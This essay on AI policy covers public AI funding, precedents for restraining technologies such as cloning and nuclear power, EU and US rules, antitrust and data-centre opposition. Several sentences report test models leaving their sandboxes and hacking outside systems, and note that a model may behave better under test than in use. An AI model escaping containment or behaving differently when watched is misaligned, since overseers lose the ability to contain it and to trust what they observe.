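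Korinek wants public funders to assess how each proposal would affect workers, but it is hard to know which innovations help them. The 2021 draft finds that if machines and labour are hard to substitute for each other, which the draft describes as the more realistic case, a government that wants higher wages should raise the productivity of machines rather than of workers, because labour then becomes the scarce input. This would surprise most assessors. If machines can easily replace workers, the government should raise workers' productivity instead. An agency would have to judge which case applied before it could tell a good grant from a bad one, and AI may be moving the economy from one to the other.

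### What public and charitable money buys in AI

Switzerland has gone furthest in building a public language model. Two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus in September 2025. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The developers published the parameters, the code and the means to reconstruct the training data, which covers more than 1,000 languages, including Romansh. Training took about 6 million chip-hours on a public supercomputer, which would cost about $15 million at a commercial rent of around $2.50 per chip-hour.

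The United States has focused on giving researchers access to computers. In 2023 a federal task force proposed a National AI Research Resource costing $2.6 billion over six years. The National Science Foundation has run a much smaller pilot since January 2024, partly with computing donated by companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft. In September 2025 California enacted a law to create CalCompute, a public computing cluster. A plan is due by January 2027, and the project can go ahead only if the legislature funds it separately.

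Europe is spending more. The JUPITER supercomputer in Germany, which opened in 2025 with about 24,000 AI chips, cost €500 million. That year, the European Commission announced a plan to raise €20 billion from public and private sources for several "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each.

Donors pay for much of the AI safety research done outside the labs. Open Philanthropy, a foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving, offered $40 million for technical safety research in 2025. METR, which evaluates AI models, received $17 million from a group of donors in 2024.

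OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, or $137 million a day. The table shows how long each budget would last at that rate.

| Project | Budget | Time at OpenAI's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training Apertus | about $15 million | under 3 hours |
| Open Philanthropy's 2025 safety grants | $40 million | 7 hours |
| LawZero's promised public money | C$300 million | a day and a half |
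| JUPITER | €500 million | about 4 days |
| US research resource, as proposed | $2.6 billion over six years | 19 days |
| European gigafactories, as announced | €20 billion | between 5 and 6 months |

*The budgets cover different things and periods, and the conversions from other currencies are approximate.*

### What needs a frontier model?

Of these budgets, only Europe's could pay for an attempt at the frontier, and even Europe's plan divides the money between several sites. Some goals depend less on the size of the budget. A linguist who wants a model that handles Romansh needs good Romansh text far more than another 100,000 chips. Researchers studying how training data affects a model's behaviour need to see the data, which Apertus allows and the frontier labs don't.

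Narrow scientific models can also be cheap to train. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 in about 11 days on 128 cores of a type of processor that Google introduced in 2018. The model learned from about 170,000 protein structures that scientists had worked out over decades, mostly with public money, and put in an open database. No investor would have paid for that database, since its value lay in being free to everyone. More open databases like it, in medicine or materials science, are probably among the best things public money could buy for AI.

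Other goals do seem to require frontier models. If Bengio is right that a guard must be as capable as the agent it monitors, one built on last year's budget may be useless. Some dangerous behaviour may also appear only in the most capable models, in which case outside researchers depend on the labs for access. A public agent competing with the labs for customers would have to catch up with them every few months, which is difficult when a legislature sets its budget once a year.

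Pull funding avoids some of this, because a government wouldn't have to own the computers. It could promise to buy a safer agent from whoever builds one. The vaccine donors could specify which strains a vaccine had to cover and have the World Health Organization check, but nobody can yet write an equally reliable specification for a safe AI agent, and a model may behave better under test than in use. Paying for narrower results, such as a method that finds flaws deliberately hidden in a model, looks more practical.

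A government that wanted its own frontier AI lab badly enough could pay for one. The US government spends around $200 billion a year on research and development, four times OpenAI's compute budget. But a government with its own lab would itself hold the power that comes from controlling the technology.

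## Can law and public pressure redirect a technology that investors want?

Governments can forbid or delay technologies that investors want to build, and voters can push them to do so. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) argues that economic forces are weaker than they look and that people slow down valuable technologies all the time. For example, US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s until the 2000s. The ban lasted for decades, but it was a mistake, since the infection was killing about 500,000 people a year.

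AI Impacts, the research group that published Grace's essay, collects such cases in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. In each case, people could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would have fallen on others. In terms of the rule for what a funder builds, *p*(*aV* + *B*) is greater than *K*, but nobody builds the technology.

### Cloned babies, reactors and modified crops

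Scottish scientists produced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, in 1996. Fertility clinics and some infertile couples stood to gain from cloning people, but many governments banned it. *The global governance of human cloning* (Langlois, 2017) describes how France and Germany asked the United Nations for a binding treaty in 2001. The talks failed because some governments also wanted to ban cloning embryos for research, which others wanted to protect. In 2005 the General Assembly instead adopted a vague, non-binding declaration by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions.

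Scientists have refrained from cloning babies without a treaty to stop them. Greely (2020), in *‘A real mystery’*, notes that many countries have never banned the practice, and that nobody had announced a recent attempt even though scientists had known for nearly seven years that they could clone human embryos. Lin (2026), in *Legal, ethical and moral dilemma of human cloning*, reports that nobody has yet succeeded. But cloning was never very tempting, because few people want a clone and both sides of the debate mostly agree that an attempt would endanger the mother and child.

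Editing an embryo's genes is a harder test, because many parents would pay for a child without an inherited disease. A Chinese court jailed the scientist He Jiankui for three years after he announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018. *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* (Hunt, 2026) reports that such editing is illegal in 70 countries, but newer techniques can change a single letter of DNA. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) describes two American start-ups in the field, one of which, Origin Genomics, hopes to gather enough safety data to persuade Congress to lift the US ban. Supporters of the ban argued largely that the technique was dangerous. As the technique improves, that argument weakens, and opponents who fear "designer babies" will increasingly have to rely on ethical arguments alone.

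Nuclear power was tempting to build because power companies could sell the electricity. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) compares how countries treated it. France embraced nuclear power after the 1973 oil crisis and gets about 70 per cent of its electricity from it. Italians voted against it in 1987, after the Chernobyl disaster, and closed all four of their plants by 1990. In the United States, protesters stopped a plant at Bodega Bay, California, in the early 1960s, and local groups grew into national ones. These groups never won a national ban, but safety rules became stricter and kept changing while plants were under construction. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much.

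AI Impacts estimates that if Americans had replaced coal with nuclear power for a fifth of their electricity, they would have saved about $16 billion a year and avoided about 20,000 early deaths a year from air pollution. The dollar figure is close to guesswork because it depends on the assumption that lighter rules would have made nuclear power $20 per megawatt-hour cheaper than coal. Replacing natural gas instead would have saved hardly any money and about 2,000 lives a year.

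The German figures are firmer. Germany decided to close its reactors after the 2011 Fukushima accident, from which Japan has confirmed one death from radiation. AI Impacts cites economists who found that closing the first half added $3.4 billion a year in operating costs and climate damage, and caused about 1,100 deaths a year. The benefit, from less nuclear waste and a lower risk of accidents, was worth $0.2 billion. Much of the harm came from burning more coal. A government that stops one technology doesn't automatically choose its replacement, and investors and power companies will turn to the next most profitable option.

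Farmers and seed companies such as Monsanto stood to gain from genetically modified crops, but European shoppers, supermarkets and environmental groups resisted them in the late 1990s. The European Union approved no new ones between 1998 and 2004. Since 2015 member states have been able to ban their cultivation, and more than half have done so. Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim's *A Meta-Analysis of the Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops* (2014) combined 147 studies and found that the crops raised yields by 22 per cent and farmers' profits by 68 per cent on average. European farmers would probably have gained less, because the largest benefits were in developing countries. Europe's resistance mainly changed where the crops grew. American farmers now plant modified varieties on more than 90 per cent of their maize and soya fields, and European farmers feed imported modified soya to their animals.

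### Does AI share the conditions that made restraint work?

In several of these cases, nobody could have captured much of the value anyway. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* calls this the biggest reason to doubt that they show strong resistance to temptation. For example, spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight might cost $1 billion to $10 billion a year and prevent trillions of dollars in damage from global warming, but no company could charge everyone who benefits. The cleaner air from nuclear power is similarly hard to charge for. These are partly cases of a low *a*, and opponents had few determined investors to overcome. AI has many determined investors, and its developers can charge for what they make.

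Countries that gave up a technology could get by without it. When Italy gave up nuclear power, it could burn gas and import French electricity, so the ban cost it money but did not threaten its security. A government that expects AI to decide who holds power will be more reluctant to stop while a rival continues. A ban in one country also achieves less with AI than with nuclear power. The danger from reactors grows about in proportion to their number, so Italy's ban reduced it even though France kept building. But if a single powerful AI system could threaten everyone, one country's ban would not protect anyone from a system built elsewhere.

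Inspectors can easily recognise a nuclear power station, but a data centre training a dangerous model may look the same from outside as one updating a search engine. This has become less of an obstacle because the largest training runs now need enormous sites and chips from very few suppliers. Inspectors would know where to go, but they would still need access to the computers to learn what was running on them.

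Building fewer reactors also led to further restraint, because companies learned less about how to build them cheaply and nuclear power stayed expensive. AI Impacts is unsure whether the same would happen with AI, since a lab may be able to develop a dangerous system without selling it. A ban on sales would still cut off the revenue and much of the investment that pay for the next model, so it would probably slow development even if labs kept using their best models themselves.

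AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that preventing an invention is much easier than stopping its spread, because inventing takes capital, skilled people and a promising market, while copying takes far less. A limit on models that nobody has trained yet is therefore more likely to work than a limit on models that anyone can already download.

Alarming incidents have turned the public against AI, as they did with nuclear power. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed that models under test had reached systems outside their test environments. Memorable accidents helped opponents of nuclear power for decades, though the German case shows that the response to an accident can do more harm than the accident itself.

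### Binding rules and promises

The European Union has the strongest binding powers over frontier AI. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, and requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks. The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026), the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

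If the fine were based on OpenAI's current revenue of about $50 billion a year, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, or 11 days of its planned compute spending for 2026. The actual maximum would be lower because the law uses the previous year's turnover. Losing European customers would hurt OpenAI far more, so the power to restrict sales is the more serious threat.

A first test may come soon. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month, over AI agents that left their test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026) reports that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the Commission has little power over a model until its developer puts it on the market, and the developer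 could use it internally for months before then.

The United States has no comparable federal law. Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. At the federal level, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general.) Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of checks. Each company is to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team test that monitoring, hire an outside auditor and put an independent committee of its board in charge.

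The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI firms should police themselves. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the meeting but did not sign. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that the administration had seemed to be moving toward more oversight in June, when Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before release.

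At a meeting on 3 December, the companies set deadlines for the accord. They agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Their board committees "will aim" to meet by the same January date. Outsiders will soon be able to see whether the companies have hired auditors, but the quality of the audits will be harder to judge. The accord neither appoints a common auditor nor specifies a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, so a lab can choose an auditor it expects to be lenient.

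The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is weaker still. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and to warn one another about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the agreement has no deadlines and no shared limits on risk.

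Voluntary promises like these can spread a practice before anyone knows enough to write it into law, and a company that breaks a public promise gives legislators an argument for making it binding. But such a promise is weakest when a lab is falling behind its competitors, because keeping it then does the most harm to the lab's position.

### A ban or a set of brakes

Two American proposals would go further. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would outlaw superintelligence and systems with any of a list of "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason magazine's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) objects that the list would catch systems already in use. In November Casar prioritized a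 narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei opposes a general pause. His November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* announces Anthropic's own training delay and outlines a law that would let development continue under supervision. Labs would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and let evaluators work inside the company. The government could block a training run it judged too risky. A lab with a much stronger new model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei's earlier essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's slow-speaking tree, and a compulsory wait would give them a little more time.

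The proposals differ in how far they would change the direction of innovation. Amodei's law would mostly change the pace of frontier AI and the precautions around it. Investors would still expect to earn the most from general agents, but somewhat later. A ban would remove that reward, and investors would put their money elsewhere. Some might go to AI that designs drugs, but a ban would not steer it toward alternatives such as Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI, which has few paying customers. As with German coal, what replaced general agents would depend on what else was profitable.

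A ban also needs a definition that officials can apply. This was easier for nuclear power because everyone agrees on what a reactor is. Too broad a definition of forbidden AI would block useful software, while too narrow a one would let labs train models just below the limit. Amodei's version avoids some of this problem because evaluators could judge each model, but it depends heavily on who the evaluators are. Neither proposal has become law, and either would need the signature of a president who prefers self-policing.

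### Competition law

Safety rules don't determine who owns the labs. Competition law addresses the concentration of power more directly by stopping companies from buying or excluding their rivals.

Merger law has so far had trouble with AI deals that are not formal takeovers. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority spent more than a year considering whether Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI amounted to a merger. In March 2025 it concluded that Microsoft had a material influence on OpenAI but had not gained control, so the authority could not investigate the deal as a merger. It did treat Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's staff as a merger, but cleared it in 2024 because Inflection was not a strong competitor. In December 2025 Nvidia made a similar deal, reportedly worth $20 billion, to license the chip start-up Groq's technology and hire its founder.

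The US Federal Trade Commission studied Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. Its staff report of January 2025 warned that such partnerships could limit other developers' access to chips and engineers, make it costly for a lab to change cloud provider, and give the cloud companies sensitive information. The report did not order the companies to change anything.

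The need for capital can weaken a legal remedy, as it did in a US case against Google. After the Justice Department proved that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, it asked the court to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic. Anthropic objected that this would damage its ability to raise money, and in March 2025 the department dropped the demand. But that September the judge barred Google from making exclusive contracts to distribute its search engine or its Gemini app, which may stop it from using its search monopoly to gain one in AI.

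Even vigorous antitrust enforcement would not make a frontier model cheaper to train, so it can keep the market open only to those who can raise *K*. Enforcement can also conflict with safety. If the leading labs agreed among themselves to delay their models, a court might treat them as a cartel restricting supply. This gives labs that want to slow down together one reason to ask for a law, or at least a clear exemption.

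### Neighbours and donors

The public has had its most visible effect on data centres. Residents object to their noise, water use and effect on electricity bills, and to AI itself. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* counted at least 75 American projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in the first three months of the year, roughly as much as in all of 2025. Legislators in 14 states proposed statewide moratoriums, and Maine came within one House vote of passing one.

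It is easier to delay a project than to cancel it. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) cites figures from the firm Relae showing that opposition ended 16 projects worth $64 billion in the third quarter, compared with seven projects a year earlier. Local governments refused permission for seven of the 16 and stopped four through zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five.

If the $64 billion includes chips, it would have paid for about 1.7 gigawatts of capacity at Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, which is a substantial loss in a single quarter. But local opposition is a poor tool for choosing between kinds of AI, because companies can move a project to a friendlier town or country, and a refused permit affects a hospital's AI as much as a superintelligence project. It could still slow the whole field by raising the cost of compute, and the history of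 Bodega Bay suggests that local campaigns can grow into national ones. In November, 43 cities voted to restrict data centres.

In response, two political networks with AI industry backers spent a combined total of at least $117 million on the 2026 midterm elections. Most of the figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, and the donor figures come from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

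| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | light federal rules | stricter oversight |
| Main donors | OpenAI's president Greg Brockman; investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Anthropic |
| Spending | at least $54 million | more than $63 million |
| Candidates who won | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

*Two of Leading the Future's 48 races were still undecided.*

The win rates of 85 and 59 per cent are a poor measure of influence, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. Its clearest success was in a New York primary in June, where it spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI safety law. Public First's side spent about $15 million for him, and he lost by 39 per cent to 35, according to UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*. But OpenAI's employees protested so strongly that Brockman dropped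 a planned second donation of $25 million.

Voters' mood seems to have mattered more in the general election. Two-thirds of voters said in an exit poll that AI will do society more harm than good. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) describes Democrats in Texas and Ohio who beat Republican incumbents after campaigning against data centres. The industry's groups spent $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, a safe Republican state, and she lost. A national swing to the Democrats explains part of these results, so nobody can tell how many votes the issue of AI changed.

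Money may be more useful after the election. A bill needs the support of both houses of Congress and the president, so a group that opposes it has to win over only one of them. Leading the Future's spokesman made a similar point when he said that AI regulation can't pass without 60 votes in the Senate. A network that loses many races can therefore still block laws it opposes.

### When safety rules protect the strong

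Anthropic paid for much of the campaign for stricter rules, and that funding makes some critics suspicious. Trump's adviser David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). He had made the same charge against the labs' September call for a slowdown.

The mechanism he fears is real. Suppose that audits, evaluators and lawyers cost every frontier lab $200 million a year. That is $1 per user for a lab with 200 million users but $20 for a newcomer with 10 million, which is all that each user contributes towards development in the earlier example. Genetically modified crops offer a precedent. An industry-commissioned survey by the consultancy Phillips McDougall in 2011 found that bringing a new trait to market cost $136 million on average, including about $35 million for regulatory tests and approvals. Few universities or small seed companies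 could afford that, so campaigners who disliked Monsanto helped create a market that only companies of its size could enter.

Whether Amodei's plan would do the same depends on the details. A law can exempt small developers, as California's does by applying its heaviest duties only to companies with revenue above $500 million. The compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days would mainly delay whoever has the strongest model, and a follower could use that time to catch up, so a lab that wanted only to protect its lead would be unlikely to propose it. The government's power to block training is more worrying, because officials could use it against a lab they disliked, and an established lab would have more lobbyists than a new one. Sacks's charge is too sweeping for the whole plan but is a fair warning about this part. The risks could still be real even if the charge is fair, since a rule can be necessary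 and also suit the company that proposed it.

In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, the computer scientist Andy Konwinski worries less about government rules than about those set by AI labs. He accepts that advanced AI could help people make biological weapons or mount cyberattacks, but objects that a handful of companies now decide, in the name of safety, who may work at the frontier and on what. His example is a policy under which Anthropic could silently worsen its model's answers when a user seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic withdrew the policy after researchers complained, but Konwinski thinks the real mistake was to assume that the decision was Anthropic's to make.

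Konwinski also argues that secrecy makes AI less safe, because aviation and medicine improved when many people could look for mistakes. He wants a research commons, funded with public and charitable money, where scientists could use frontier-scale computers and the best models without joining a lab. He would pattern it on the early internet, whose designers kept its protocols open. The comparison omits cost. Anyone could adopt a protocol for almost nothing, but he himself estimates that a new frontier model costs billions. He concedes that a commons could not match the largest labs' budgets, and hopes that limited resources would push its researchers towards ideas the labs overlook.

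The usual reply is that open access spreads dangerous abilities along with useful ones. Investigators can learn from an air crash and ground the remaining planes, but developers can't recall an open-weight model. If the model can help someone make a pathogen, the first serious mistake might be too large to learn from. This is a strong argument against publishing the weights of the most dangerous models, but a much weaker one against letting outside scientists study them on computers that the lab or a public body controls.

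Most of what Konwinski wants from a commons needs only that second kind of access. A law could require labs to provide it and let an independent body decide who qualifies, publish its reasons and hear appeals. A researcher whom Anthropic or OpenAI turned away could then apply to that body.
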